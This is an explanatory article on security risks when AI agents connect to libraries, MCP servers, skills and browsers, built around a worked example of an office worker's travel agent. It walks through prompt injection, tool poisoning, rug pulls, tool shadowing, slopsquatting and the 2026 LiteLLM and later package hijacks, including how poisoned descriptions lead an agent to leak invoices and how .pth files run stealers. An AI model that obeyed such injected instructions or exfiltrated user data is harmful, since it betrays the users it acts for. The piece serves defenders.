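# Security risks when AI agents connect to third-party services, libraries and browsers

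## What does an AI agent connect to, and whom does it have to trust?

An AI agent is a language model that software runs in a loop, so that it can call tools (functions such as "send email" or "read file") and act on what they return. An agent can book a hotel, for example, while a chatbot without tools can only write about booking one. To do this, the agent depends on software and content that its owner did not write. One company hosts the model, another runs the mail service, volunteers maintain code libraries that the agent uses, and anybody can publish a web page that it opens. Many of the security risks of agents come from these connections, because an outside component can become malicious, have a fault, or carry text that the agent mistakes for instructions.

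Ruth is an office worker who travels often. Her agent reads her work mail, books trips on a travel website and files her expenses through the expense service's API (application programming interface, a set of requests that one program accepts from another). On Monday she types, "Book me a hotel near the Lisbon meeting and file the cost."

### The agent loop

Between Ruth and the model sits the host application, the program that runs the model, holds its settings and carries out its tool calls. The model only produces text. "The model never runs anything on its own," as Anthropic's *How tool use works* puts it. Ruth's request sets off the following loop:

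1. The host sends the model her request, along with a list of tools. Each tool has a name, a description in plain English and a list of the arguments it takes.
2. The model replies with a structured request for a tool call, in effect "search the mail for 'Lisbon'".
3. The host runs the search.
4. The host adds the result to the conversation as text and sends everything back to the model.
5. The model requests another call, and the host repeats steps 3 and 4 until the model writes an ordinary answer instead.

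The model receives very little information about the tools it calls. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), a page of the specification for a widely used tool standard, gives the example of a tool that fetches the weather. The model receives the tool's name, the description "Get current weather information for a location" and one argument to fill in, a city or zip code. The tool returns a short text with the temperature and conditions. The model doesn't receive the tool's code, so if that code also copied the user's address book to a stranger, neither the description nor the result would have to reveal it.

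Text also stays in the prompt after it arrives. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how OpenAI's coding agent Codex appends each tool's output to the prompt and sends the whole prompt back to the model. A sentence from the second tool result is therefore still there when the fortieth result arrives, unless the host has condensed the conversation to save space. Bolin notes that an agent could make hundreds of calls in one turn.

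### Five kinds of connection

Ruth's host application reaches the model through one API and her expense service through another. The model's vendor receives whatever the host sends, including any mail quoted in the prompt. Some tools run on the vendor's servers. When a developer enables web search or code execution on Anthropic's platform, Anthropic's servers usually finish the call before the host receives any record of it. The host runs most other tools itself and can inspect each call before running it.

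Ruth's mail comes through an MCP server. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a common standard that host applications use to find and call external tools, and an MCP server is a program that offers one or more tools through it. A vendor can run the server remotely, or Ruth can run it on her laptop, where, according to Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices*, it may have direct access to her system. Under the architecture that Model Context Protocol documents, the host keeps the full conversation, and no server should be able to read all of it or see into another server. This design limits what a server receives but does much less to limit what it sends, because the host puts the results from every server into the same prompt. The host also may not confine the server. In Codex, Bolin writes, the sandbox (limits on file and network access) covers only the built-in tool for running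 shell commands, and MCP servers have to enforce their own limits.

A skill is an installable package of instructions, sometimes with scripts, that teaches an agent a task. Ruth's agent has one on how her employer categorises expenses. At startup the agent gets only the name and description of each skill, and the model opens the full instructions when the task seems to call for them (Anthropic, *Equipping agents for the real world with Agent Skills*, 2025). Most skills are prose. Koc, Rivera and colleagues (*ClawHub Security Signals*, 2026) collected 67,453 public skills from the registry of OpenClaw, an open-source agent, and found code files in about 10% of them. "Plugin" is a looser word for any add-on that extends a host application.

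The host application is built with an orchestration library, such as LangChain or Microsoft's AutoGen, which manages the agent's model calls, tools and memory. The library runs inside the host, so it typically handles the same messages and keys as the host.

The travel website has no API for customers, so the agent operates a browser. It reads the page, clicks and fills in forms while logged in as Ruth, and the site may have no way to tell its clicks from hers. The browser's same-origin policy stops scripts on one website from reading another's data, but an agent that reads both sites can carry text between them.

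Agents gained these connections quickly. In 2023, OpenAI introduced ChatGPT plugins, which let outside companies describe their services in plain language for the model to call. An evaluation of that ecosystem, cited by Koc and colleagues, traced privacy and safety concerns to the plugins' third-party authorship and their reliance on natural-language descriptions. MCP followed in November 2024 (PPC Land, *MCP forces ad tech to rebuild agent servers as sessions disappear*, 2026). According to the Agentic AI Foundation, its designers had in mind one desktop application talking to a program on the same machine. By July 2026, developers were downloading its main software kits close to half a billion times a month, according to Model Context Protocol (2026), though automated builds inflate such figures. Anthropic introduced skills in October 2025 and made the format an open standard that December.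 Within two days, OpenAI had added skills to the Codex documentation (Willison, 2025).

### Keys, tokens and packages

An agent uses a credential, a secret that grants access, to prove to each service whom it is acting for. The simplest credential is an API key, a long string that the host attaches to every request. In Anthropic's sample code, the key comes from an environment variable, a setting that the operating system passes to a program. Any other code running inside that program can usually read the key too, and anyone who has a copy can generally use it.

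That sort of key would suit Ruth's mail poorly, and her password would be worse. Hardt (2012), in *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework*, lists the problems with giving passwords to outside applications. The application has to store the password and gets overly broad access. Ruth could not cut off one application without changing the password for all of them, and a break-in at any one would expose everything the password protects. OAuth replaces the password with an access token. Hardt's example is a printing service that needs someone's photos from a photo-sharing site. The owner signs in with a server that the photo site trusts and approves the request, and that server issues the printing service a token. Each token has a lifetime and a scope, which lists what it permits. An application can use a second credential, the refresh token, to get a new access token when the old one expires,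 so its access can continue long after Ruth clicked "allow".

Scopes limit access only coarsely. A scope that permits reading mail usually covers every message, including those unrelated to the agent's task, such as messages about salaries. Anyone who steals the token gets the same access. MCP does not guarantee even this limited protection. Zha, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Agent Smith in Action* that its OAuth scheme is optional and that, by public accounts, developers have adopted it unevenly, so many installations only partly check identity.

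Developers install libraries from a package registry, a public store such as PyPI for Python or npm for JavaScript. A library has dependencies, other packages it needs to run, and those have dependencies of their own. Ruth's employer may have picked a single orchestration library and received dozens of packages by people nobody in the company has heard of. Attackers have exploited this for years. Koc and colleagues review methods including packages with names that resemble popular ones, code that runs during installation, and the takeover of a maintainer's account. An attack that reaches its victims through software or a service they already trust is called a supply-chain attack.

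### Why agents differ from ordinary software

Everything so far, apart from the model, would also apply to a conventional travel-booking program. But text can redirect an agent. Prompt injection is text in the material an agent reads that makes it follow an attacker's instructions. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a recruiter's system that uses a model to score CVs. One candidate hides a line in their CV telling the model to approve it for interview, and the model may do so.

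The title refers to an older attack in which a visitor types database commands into a web form and the database runs them. Programmers can reliably prevent this with parameterised queries, which send the command and the visitor's data to the database separately, so that it never executes the data. A language model has no equivalent separation. It predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) from all the text so far, whether that text came from Ruth, a tool description or a stranger's email. Developers do label parts of the prompt by source and train models to give some labels more weight. David C thinks these measures add a distinction that the underlying technology lacks, and that prompt injection may never be completely preventable.

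Not every injection works. Rashidi (2026), in *Depth-Dependent Indirect Prompt Injection in Tool-Calling ReAct Agents*, planted instructions at different points in a series of tool results. Position mattered most. Cleaning only the first result would have caught 67% of the successful injections. Anthropic's Claude Haiku followed none of the planted instructions, partly because it resisted them and partly because it made few tool calls. Published success rates can also be too high because of how attacks are scored. In *Silent Failures in Agentic Security Evaluation* (2026), a scoring program that counted any use of the attacker's chosen tool as a success reported a rate of 21.7%, while checking what the agent did with the tool gave 1.2%. One model's reported rate fell from 62.8% to zero after corrections, even though the model had reached the planted text in 41 of 43 attacks.

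An agent that blocks every attack in a fixed test may still fail against a real attacker, who can reword an attack and try again. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) says the most effective real attacks increasingly resemble social engineering, which means manipulating people into doing what the attacker wants. An attack on Ruth's agent would probably be a plausible note about her booking, without a phrase like "ignore previous instructions" that a filter could catch. The Decoder's *OpenAI admits prompt injection may never be fully solved* reports that OpenAI has conceded that hard guarantees against injection are "challenging".

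An injected instruction does damage because of the authority the agent already holds. Computer security has long called a program in this position a confused deputy, meaning one tricked into using its authority for someone who lacks it. The term comes from Hardy's *The Confused Deputy*, which tells a nearly true story about a company that sold computer time. The company's compiler (a program that translates code) had permission to write usage statistics into its home directory, which also held the company's billing file. Users could name a file to receive debugging output, and one user named the billing file. Because the compiler had permission to write in that directory, the operating system let it overwrite the bills.

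Hardy's remedy was to give the compiler a separate "capability" for each file, a reference that identifies the file and carries permission to write to it. The compiler would then write debugging output using only the permission the user had supplied. This is hard to copy in an agent because Ruth's request and a stranger's email both feed into the model's next tool call, and the call reaches the host with nothing that reliably shows whose request it serves. David C therefore calls language models "inherently confusable" deputies and recommends limiting what they can do rather than hoping to fix the confusion.

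Reviewing the code in advance also helps less than usual. In a conventional program, the developer writes down which function calls which, and a reviewer can trace the path. With an agent, the model or the user picks the order of calls at run time, and Zha and colleagues stress that the links between tools appear in no source file. Harm can then come from a combination of actions that are each permitted. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) lists this among the properties that set agents apart from models without tools or memory. Ruth's agent, for example, may read her mail and may write a note on an expense claim, but nobody decided that it may copy her mail into such a note.

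### Whom Ruth's agent trusts

For the Lisbon trip, the agent relies on at least these parties:

| Party | Its part in the trip | What a failure could expose |
|---|---|---|
| Maker of the host application | Runs the loop, stores settings and keys | Everything the agent can reach |
| Model vendor | Hosts the model that picks each call | All prompts, including quoted mail |
| Maintainers of the orchestration library and its dependencies | Write code that runs inside the host | Keys and messages the host handles |
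| Package registry | Delivers that code | The same, through a substituted package |
| Mail provider and operator of the mail server for MCP | Search and send mail | The mailbox and its OAuth token |
| Author of the expense skill, and the registry that carries it | Supply filing instructions and perhaps scripts | The agent's conduct when it files a claim |
| Maker of the browser | Opens and operates web pages | Logged-in sessions |
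| Travel website | Lists hotels, takes the booking | Payment details and travel plans |
| Expense service | Accepts the claim | Financial records and the API key |
| Anyone who can email Ruth or post a hotel review | Writes text that the agent reads | Whatever the agent has authority to do |

Ruth chose perhaps three of them. Those in the last row have no agreement with her, but her agent can't be useful without reading what they write.

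Trust in these parties can fail because a supplier turns malicious or someone hijacks it. Someone who steals a library maintainer's registry password can publish a version that copies API keys, and the host may install it at the next update. A supplier can also make a mistake. The expense service, for example, might issue a key that lets the agent approve claims as well as file them. Even an honest supplier can pass on hostile text. The mail provider and the MCP server might deliver a message unchanged, including a paragraph that tells the agent to forward last month's invoices to an outside address.

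The cause matters because it determines who can act on it. A check before installation may catch a hijacked release, and a vendor can patch its own mistake. When hostile text comes through an honest supplier, there is no broken component to replace, since a mail service, for example, has to carry what people write. Real attacks can combine these causes. A malicious supplier that operates an MCP server can attack using only text, by hiding instructions in a tool description, and a key with too many permissions makes every successful injection more damaging.

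## What happens when a library that agents run on is hijacked?

A hijacked library runs inside the host application with the host's access, so the attacker doesn't need to fool the model. On 24 March 2026, attackers who had got in through a security scanner published two malicious versions of LiteLLM, an open-source library that many agents use to reach their models. Software that automatically fetched the newest version that day could give the attackers every key on the machine.

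### From a scanner to LiteLLM

LiteLLM is a model gateway that takes a program's requests in one format and passes them on to OpenAI, Anthropic or dozens of other providers. BerriAI, the company behind it, tests and publishes new versions through an automated build system. That system also ran Trivy, an open-source scanner that searches software for known security holes.

In late February, attackers exploited a faulty setting in Trivy's build system and stole a privileged access token, according to Aqua Security's *Ongoing Investigation and Continued Remediation* (2026). Aqua, which maintains Trivy, replaced its credentials on 1 March but missed some. SOCRadar's *LiteLLM Supply Chain Attack* (2026) attributes the February theft to an autonomous agent called hackerbot-claw, and the attacks that followed to TeamPCP, a criminal group.

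On 19 March, TeamPCP used the surviving credentials to publish a malicious Trivy release. It also redirected 76 of the 77 version labels on a component that runs Trivy inside other projects' build systems. Projects that referred to the component by one of those labels then ran the attackers' code without changing anything. The code copied secrets and then ran the real scan, so the results looked normal.

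Dholakia and Jaff (2026), LiteLLM's chief executive and chief technology officer, describe in *Security Townhall Updates* how this affected LiteLLM. Its build system installed Trivy unpinned, meaning it took whatever version was available instead of a fixed, checked one. All the build steps shared one environment, which held the credentials for publishing releases as long-lived secrets that a scanner could read. With those credentials, the attackers could upload packages straight to PyPI without changing LiteLLM's public source code.

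The evidence that the attack began with Trivy looks solid, though nobody has publicly identified the machine that ran the poisoned copy. Boost Security's *TeamPCP Compromises LiteLLM* found that the build job that ran Trivy had access to more than 230 secrets, but the logs it sampled from 19 to 24 March all show the clean version of the scanner. The poisoned copy may have run in another job or on a developer's machine. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) also traces the attack to a token exposed through Trivy.

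The attackers published version 1.82.7 of LiteLLM at 10:39 UTC and version 1.82.8 thirteen minutes later. At 11:48 a researcher posted a warning on the project's GitHub page. The attackers closed it at 12:49 using the chief executive's GitHub account, which they controlled. Boost Security counted 293 comments like "Thanks, that helped!" that buried the discussion. Many came from accounts that seem to belong to real developers, whose logins the attackers had probably stolen earlier.

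### Code that runs at every start

In version 1.82.7 of LiteLLM, the malicious code was in the part that runs the gateway as a server. It ran only when a program loaded that part, so it didn't affect developers who used LiteLLM only as an ordinary library. Version 1.82.8 added a file called `litellm_init.pth`, which allowed malicious code to run even when that part wasn't loaded.

Python keeps installed packages in a folder called site-packages. Each time Python starts, it reads any file there whose name ends in .pth. These files mostly list other folders where Python should look for code, but Python also executes any line in them that begins with the word "import". The attack therefore worked like this:

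1. Someone installs the package, and the installer copies the .pth file into site-packages.
2. Any Python program starts in the same environment, including one that has nothing to do with LiteLLM.
3. Python reads the .pth file and executes the attackers' line before it reaches the program itself.
4. That line starts the credential stealer in the background.

A developer who searched their own code for uses of LiteLLM would find nothing wrong. Boost Security notes that the only way to opt out is to start Python with an option that turns off this whole stage of start-up. Python's core developers know about the risk, but Trend Micro's *Your AI Gateway Was a Backdoor* explains that they have kept the feature because legitimate software depends on it. Recent versions of Python do skip hidden .pth files.

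The attackers made a mistake in step 4. The background stealer was itself a Python program, so starting it triggered the .pth file again, which started another stealer, and so on until the machine ran out of memory. The attack came to light when this crashed the machine of an engineer at the research company FutureSearch. The engineer was using Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, and an MCP plugin in it had pulled in LiteLLM as a dependency. FutureSearch's *litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI (March 2026)* (2026) traced the crash to the .pth file. Trend Micro thinks that without the bug the stealer could have run unnoticed for days or weeks.

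The stealer searched for more than 50 categories of secrets, including cloud keys, database passwords, cryptocurrency wallets and the keys that log developers in to servers. If a machine belonged to a Kubernetes cluster (a group of servers managed together), the stealer tried to install itself on every other server in the cluster. It also left behind a program that checked every 50 minutes for something new to run.

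A model gateway is a good place to put such a stealer. It holds keys for many model providers and serves many applications, so one copy may have access to all of a company's model accounts. It also often runs near production databases and cloud services. Many companies have it without choosing it, because orchestration tools such as CrewAI and DSPy install it as a dependency.

Trend Micro thinks TeamPCP did not set out to attack AI systems, and that LiteLLM was just one of the projects whose credentials the group had collected. CloudSEK (2026), a threat intelligence firm, predicts that attackers will deliberately target AI software from now on. CloudSEK sells monitoring for AI software, so its prediction calls for some caution, but an attack in September fits it well.

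### How many were hit?

Sources disagree on how long the attack lasted. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) gives about 40 minutes from 10:39. NHS England's *LiteLLM PyPI Package Compromise* (2026), an alert to British health organisations, reports that the packages were available until 13:38, almost three hours. PyPI gives 2 hours and 32 minutes from upload to quarantine.

PyPI's figure is the most believable, since PyPI carried out the quarantine. PyPI received the first report 1 hour and 19 minutes after the upload, so the 40-minute figure would mean it blocked the packages before anyone reported them. Anyone who searched old build logs only up to 11:20 would miss most of the exposure, though LiteLLM advised its users to treat any installation up to 16:00 as suspect.

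PyPI counted more than 119,000 downloads of the malicious versions. FutureSearch's *LiteLLM Hack* counted 46,996, but only over the 46 minutes it thought they were available. Neither figure is a count of victims, because one build system can download a package many times in a day, and version 1.82.7 harmed only those who loaded the server part. The downloads do show that many users had not fixed LiteLLM to a specific version. PyPI estimates that 40% to 50% of all LiteLLM installations were fetching the latest release automatically. FutureSearch found that 88% of the 2,337 PyPI packages that directly depend on LiteLLM would have accepted a malicious version. LiteLLM's official Docker image, a ready-made copy of the gateway with fixed dependencies, was safe.

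In August, CloudSEK published much larger numbers. It listed more than 2,500 organisations and reported 434,000 "CI/CD pipelines potentially exposed", meaning automated build systems. CloudSEK had obtained files that it believes the attackers captured, and used the names and addresses in them to work out whose systems they came from. It warns that the figures describe "reconstructed exposure" and don't prove that anyone broke into every listed organisation. It told The Hacker News (2026) that the 434,000 are captured files and transfers of stolen data. One file corresponds to roughly one run of one job, so a single busy pipeline could account for thousands of them.

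Most of this exposure also seems to have had nothing to do with LiteLLM. SOCRadar checked the records of 2,188 organisations and found that 2,085 (95%) were already in the data before 24 March, the day the malicious LiteLLM versions appeared. The other 103 first appear that day. The earliest record dates from 18 minutes after the attackers built the malicious Trivy release. SecurityWeek later added SOCRadar's correction below its story, *Over 2,500 Organizations Impacted by LiteLLM Supply Chain Attack*, but did not change the headline.

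Confirmed victims are far fewer. The Hacker News lists Mercor, an AI recruiting company, which said the malicious LiteLLM versions had affected it. Two other cases began with the Trivy attack. Attackers used credentials from it to enter the code repositories of Checkmarx, a security company, and the EU's incident response team concluded that they had taken about 91.7 gigabytes of compressed data from a European Commission cloud account. More victims may emerge, because withdrawing a package doesn't disable keys that someone has already copied. The FBI warned in July that criminals would probably use the stolen credentials long after the original attack, and SOCRadar found a seller offering the data on Telegram.

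### Later hijacks

TeamPCP's campaign continued after the LiteLLM attack. SOCRadar lists Mistral AI among the later targets. Attackers hijacked mistralai, the company's package for calling its models, in May 2026. LiteLLM was hit again in October, when LiteLLM (2026) found that its own release pipeline had built, signed and published a malicious version. Two attacks in the autumn targeted software made specifically for agents.

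In September, attackers hijacked MemOS, MemTensor's library for giving agents a long-term memory. Zanki (2026), in *MemTensor npm and PyPI Packages Compromised in Credential-Stealing Supply Chain Attack*, reported that both the Python package and a plugin for the OpenClaw agent delivered programs that steal developers' secrets. The attackers avoided installation scripts, which many security tools watch for, and attached their code to things the agent does anyway.

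The plugin ran the stealer when the agent started and each time the agent recalled a memory. *首波AI代理記憶體供應鏈攻擊現蹤 npm與PyPI平台遭蠕蟲入侵* (林, 2026), a Chinese-language news report, describes how the plugin also passed the user's current prompt to the stealer at each recall. If Ruth's agent had used this plugin, the attackers could have received her Lisbon request along with her employer's keys. This stealer could keep collecting whatever the user typed, while an ordinary credential stealer takes what is on the disk and in the settings. It also contained functions that used stolen tokens to publish infected copies of other packages, although nobody had seen it spread that way when the report appeared.

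Accounts differ on how the attackers got in. According to 林, they added code through a maintainer's GitHub account. ClawBeat's *Compromised MemTensor Packages Deliver sckit Credential Stealer via npm and PyPI* (2026), a summary of press coverage, says they took publishing tokens from the release pipeline. Both could be true, since someone who can change a project's code can often change its pipeline.

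On 17 November, attackers hijacked Microsoft Agent Framework, an orchestration library. They uploaded version 1.26.1 to PyPI at 20:35 UTC and version 1.26.2 at 21:08, and both were gone by 21:30, according to *Microsoft agent-framework Compromised* (Read, 2026), a report for the security company Wiz. Each version contained a .pth file, as in the LiteLLM attack. That method still worked eight months after security companies had described it in detail.

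According to Socket's *Microsoft’s agent-framework PyPI package Compromised with Credential Stealer* (2026), the code looked for credentials for build systems and for Azure, Microsoft's cloud. Read could not confirm how the attackers gained access, and KBY Technologies' *Microsoft agent-framework PyPI Package Hijacked* (2026) found that Microsoft had still not explained it five days later.

| Package | How attackers got in | What triggered the code | What it took |
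|---|---|---|---|
| LiteLLM, March 2026 | Publishing token exposed through Trivy, exact machine unknown | Loading the server part (1.82.7), or any Python start (1.82.8) | Cloud, server, database and model keys, wallets |
| MemTensor's MemOS, September 2026 | Maintainer's GitHub account or release pipeline, accounts differ | Agent start and each memory recall in the plugin, normal use of the library in Python | Keys for cloud, code and payment services, and the user's prompts |
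| Microsoft Agent Framework, November 2026 | Not explained as of 22 November | Any Python start | Azure, Azure DevOps and GitHub Actions credentials |

The Agent Framework attack was probably much smaller than the LiteLLM attack. Read puts the package at about 41,000 downloads a week, or four a minute. At that rate, it would have had about 220 downloads in the 55 minutes from the first upload until both versions were gone. LiteLLM normally gets about 1,700 downloads a minute.

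### The arithmetic of many suppliers

Attacks on any one supplier are rare, but a company that runs agents has many suppliers. Suppose that Ruth's employer depends on 40 of them, and that each has a 1% chance of being compromised in a given year. If the risks are independent, one supplier gets through the year safely with probability 0.99, and all 40 do so with probability 0.99^40, which is about 0.67. The chance of at least one compromise is therefore

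1 − 0.99^40 ≈ 0.33,

or about 33%. The 1% is an assumption and the answer depends heavily on it. With a yearly risk of 0.1% per supplier the result is about 4%, and with 5% it is about 87%.

The formula also assumes that break-ins at different suppliers are independent, but in March one led to others. TeamPCP hijacked Trivy on 19 March and collected credentials from projects that ran it. Within a day the group was using stolen tokens to publish infected npm packages, 28 of them in under a minute, according to Trend Micro. It reached Checkmarx's scanner on 23 March and LiteLLM on 24 March. PyPI describes this as a cycle in which each hijacked package yields credentials for hijacking the next. It happened again in May. A week after a compromise of TanStack, a family of JavaScript libraries, attackers used credentials from it to publish a malicious extension for a popular code editor, according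 to the SANS Internet Storm Center.

When many suppliers rely on the same tool, the shared risk affects how many are compromised in a bad year more than how often a bad year comes. Suppose, using invented numbers, that all 40 of a company's suppliers run the same scanner, that the scanner has a 2% chance of being hijacked each year, and that a hijack gives the attackers a one-in-four chance of getting into each supplier. The shared scanner raises the chance of at least one compromise in a year only from 33% to 34%, but it raises the chance of ten or more from less than one in 100 billion to more than 1%. A company that could cope with replacing the keys exposed by one supplier might not cope with ten.

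The count of 40 would probably be wrong too. Ruth's employer could list LiteLLM as a supplier if it checked its dependencies carefully, but it would have no reason to list Trivy, which never ran on its computers and mattered only because LiteLLM's developers used it.

### When the agent picks the package

Coding agents now make many of the decisions about what to install that people or their build systems used to make. A developer at Ruth's company might ask an agent to add receipt scanning to the expense tool. The agent picks a package, writes the installation command and runs it, possibly without anybody reading the package name. The package's code then runs with the developer's access.

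Agents sometimes try to install a package that doesn't exist. A model predicts likely text, so it can write a plausible name, such as "receipt-text-tools", that nobody has published. Normally the installation fails. But an attacker who learns that models tend to invent this name can register it and publish malware under it. Security researchers call this slopsquatting.

*We Have a Package for You!* (Spracklen et al., 2025) measured how often models name packages that do not exist, using 576,000 code samples written by 16 models. On average, at least 5.2% of the packages named by commercial models and 21.7% of those named by open models did not exist. When the researchers took prompts that had produced an invented name and ran each ten more times, 43% of the names came back every time. An attacker could therefore collect names worth registering by asking a model ordinary programming questions.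 In an earlier test, the security researcher Bar Lanyado registered an empty package under one invented name, huggingface-cli, and it was downloaded more than 30,000 times in three months.

Those rates are out of date because they come from models from 2023 and early 2024, which wrote code without being able to look anything up. A current agent can search the registry before it installs a package, and it sees the error when an installation fails. This helps when nobody has registered the name, but not once an attacker has, because the search then finds a package and the installation succeeds. The agent would have to notice other signs, such as that the package is three days old or that no known project uses it.

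An agent can also install malware when it gets the package name right. LiteLLM was a real and popular package, and an agent that installed it at noon on 24 March without specifying a version would have received the stealer. Agents may be more exposed than people to such short attacks. A developer who updates packages once a month will usually miss a window of two and a half hours, while an agent that sets up a fresh environment for every task is much more likely to install a package during that time.

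## How do malicious tools, skills and instruction files reach an agent?

An attacker can reach an agent by publishing an MCP server or a skill under a plausible name, or by leaving a text file where the agent will read it. These methods don't require hijacking a library or waiting for a model to invent a package name.

Some of these attacks run code on the machine and others only supply text to the model, which affects which defences can work. If a user starts an MCP server on their laptop and it contains a password stealer, the stealer runs however well the model resists manipulation. Malicious text has an effect only if the model follows it. A well-trained model may ignore it, and the host can still block the resulting tool call. Many attacks use text to get code running, for example when a skill leads an agent to run an installer.

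### Attacks through tool descriptions

Suppose Ruth adds a free currency converter that a stranger offers as a remote MCP server. The server can send text to her agent in tool results and tool descriptions, even though none of its code runs on her laptop. Descriptions are especially useful to an attacker because the host puts them in the prompt before the model calls any tool.

In tool poisoning, the attacker hides instructions in a tool's description. Chu describes a server that does this as indistinguishable, to the agent, from a legitimate one. An attack on Ruth could go like this:

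1. Her host connects to the server and receives the description of a conversion tool. The first sentence explains what the tool does. A later one asks the agent to find the user's latest invoice and include its text in an argument called "context", supposedly to make the conversion more accurate.
2. The host puts the whole description in the prompt. Ruth may see only the tool's name.
3. Ruth asks what her Lisbon hotel costs in pounds. The model searches her mail for an invoice, then calls the converter with the price and the invoice text.
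4. The server returns the correct price and keeps the invoice.

The agent sends the data out in an argument to a call that Ruth wanted it to make, and she gets the right answer, so she has little reason to look further.

The converter could also be harmless when she approves it. A month later, when her host fetches the list of tools again, the server sends a description with the extra sentence. Koc and colleagues note that surveys call this a "rug pull". The attack works if the host records only that Ruth approved a tool with that name. A host can defend against it by storing a fingerprint of the description and asking her to approve the tool again whenever the text changes. The fingerprint wouldn't reveal a change in the code on the stranger's server, which can start keeping a copy of everything it receives while the description stays the same.

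One server's description can also change how the agent uses another server's tool, which security researchers call tool shadowing. Here the converter's description contains an instruction to copy all travel emails to an "archive" address. When Ruth asks her agent to write to the hotel, the agent adds that address without ever calling the converter. The mail server receives a valid request from Ruth's agent and carries it out, so an investigator examining that server would find nothing wrong. MCP's separation of servers doesn't prevent this, because both descriptions end up in the same prompt.

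Wang and colleagues (2025) measured how often models follow poisoned tool descriptions in *MCPTox*, a benchmark built on 45 real MCP servers and their 353 tools. They ran 1,312 malicious test cases, which they wrote themselves, on 20 models. Attacks succeeded most often against OpenAI's o1-mini, at a rate of 72.8%. More capable models were often more vulnerable, which makes sense because the attack depends on the model following instructions well. Even Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which refused most often, refused outright in less than 3% of cases. An attack can also fail without a refusal if the model overlooks the hidden instruction or is unable to carry it out.

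These models are out of date. OpenAI released o1-mini in 2024 and Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in early 2025, and vendors have since trained newer models to resist injected instructions. The 72.8% figure therefore shows that the method can work, but it is weak evidence of how often it works now.

A newer benchmark, *IssueTrojanBench* (Singh, Yang and Chen, 2026), tests a different route and gives no reason to think the wider problem has gone away. It covers coding agents that developers ask to fix a GitHub issue (a bug report or request). The agent reads the report, the comments and any linked documents, all of which a stranger may have written. The benchmark contains 696 malicious variants of six issues from two real open-source projects, and the headline attack success rate was 79%. Comparing this with the MCPTox figure doesn't show whether agents have become worse, because the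 two benchmarks use different attacks. An agent told to fix an issue is supposed to act on what the issue contains, so it has less reason to distrust instructions there than an agent that finds a rule about email in a currency converter.

### Servers and extensions that run code

The best-known malicious MCP server sent a copy of every email to an outsider, and it didn't need to fool a model to do so. It carried the name of Postmark, a service that delivers email for businesses, but its developer had no connection to Postmark. The developer released 15 clean versions, then one that added a hidden BCC (blind copy) field to each message. The security company Koi Security discovered the copying in September 2025.

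When an agent asked this server to send a message to one person, the server's code then added the second recipient and reported that the message had been sent. BeyondMachines points out that the agent could not detect the extra field and that users had willingly given the server full access to their email. The result is the same as in the shadowing attack on Ruth, but training the model against prompt injection would not help because the model's request was correct.

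A server that runs locally can install malware as well as misuse the data that passes through it. The Hacker News' *Fake MCP Servers on GitHub Target Claude and Cursor Users* (2026) describes two servers presented as tools for checking a user's trading volume and reward points on the cryptocurrency exchanges Lighter and Aster. The user had to copy one from GitHub and add it to the settings of an agent such as Claude, Cursor or Cline. When the agent started the server, a hidden task started too. In a test on Windows by the security company Apiiro, this task fetched an encrypted program about 18 seconds later and loaded it into memory. The malware included a credential stealer and a program that replaced any cryptocurrency address the user copied with one belonging to the attackers.

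All this happened before the agent's first tool call. A local MCP server is a program, and starting it gives its code the user's permissions. Hosts often ask for permission before a tool call, so people may not realise that the server can act before they click "allow". ThreatRoundup's *Fake MCP Servers on GitHub Rob You* (2026), which dates Apiiro's original report to 26 November, notes that the attack involved no prompt injection and no fault in the agents.

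Apiiro found that the attackers' 23 built-in wallet addresses had received about $49,900 since February. Some of that money may not have come from victims, and the total excludes anything the attackers gained from stolen passwords. The Hacker News does not report the number of victims.

The attackers manipulated GitHub's search so that people would find the servers. One of their projects came first in 18 of 54 plausible developer searches. Of the 1,319 accounts that had starred, copied or commented on the projects Apiiro measured, 1,222 looked like fakes created in batches. A bot had made more than 99% of the code changes, which made the projects look actively maintained. The stars and recent activity would have reassured even a careful developer who checked for them.

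Other groups have used the same disguise. In early 2026, Straiker, a company that secures AI agents, found a copy of an MCP server for the Oura health-tracking ring that installed a password stealer called StealC. Island, which makes a browser for businesses, later found about 7,600 malicious GitHub projects that delivered the same stealer. More than 800 of them posed as skills or MCP servers, in a wave that peaked in April. Public AI registries and catalogues listed these projects more than 600 times. Island warns that an agent looking for a new capability may find such a project by itself, which it calls AgentBaiting. The agent may then recommend or install the project before any person has looked at its page.

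An extension can be malicious even if it has the right name and comes from an official marketplace. On 29 October 2026, a tampered copy of Anthropic's Claude Code extension was available for about 11 hours in the marketplace of the code editor Cursor, according to *A backdoored extension and malicious instruction files in AI coding tools* (2026). It affected people on Windows and macOS who installed or updated the extension there during those hours. An Anthropic employee said that the versions on the company's own channels were safe.

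A malicious settings file can run code as soon as a developer opens a project folder in an editor such as Visual Studio Code. Google Cloud examined one that made the editor download code from GitHub and execute it in memory while hiding the details. An analyst confirmed that the file was malicious, and Google linked it to an attacker it already tracked. Such a file looks much like the harmless settings around it, and the editor runs its commands without a model ever reading them.

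### Skill marketplaces

Skills combine both methods. The package may contain only written instructions, which the agent carries out by running commands itself. Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, explains that a malicious skill can use the agent's files, command line and stored credentials without exploiting a software flaw. It is also hard for a model to flag a skill's instructions as suspicious, because the user installed the skill so that the agent would follow them.

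Attackers began exploiting ClawHub, the registry for the OpenClaw agent, on a large scale in late January 2026. OpenSourceMalware found 28 malicious skills from 27 to 29 January and another 386 from 31 January to 2 February. Most posed as cryptocurrency trading tools. Their macOS and Windows malware all connected to the same server, which suggests that one group was behind it.

The malicious skills' instructions listed malware as a "prerequisite". ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover Over 200 Malicious Skills on OpenClaw Distributing Password-Stealing Malware* (2026) compares this to ClickFix, an older trick in which a web page persuades visitors to infect their own computers by following what look like repair instructions. With skills, either the user or the agent can be deceived. In one variant that Trend Micro analysed, the malware was a commercial stealer for Macs. It took passwords from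 Apple's keychain and the password manager KeePass, along with files from the Desktop, Documents and Downloads folders.

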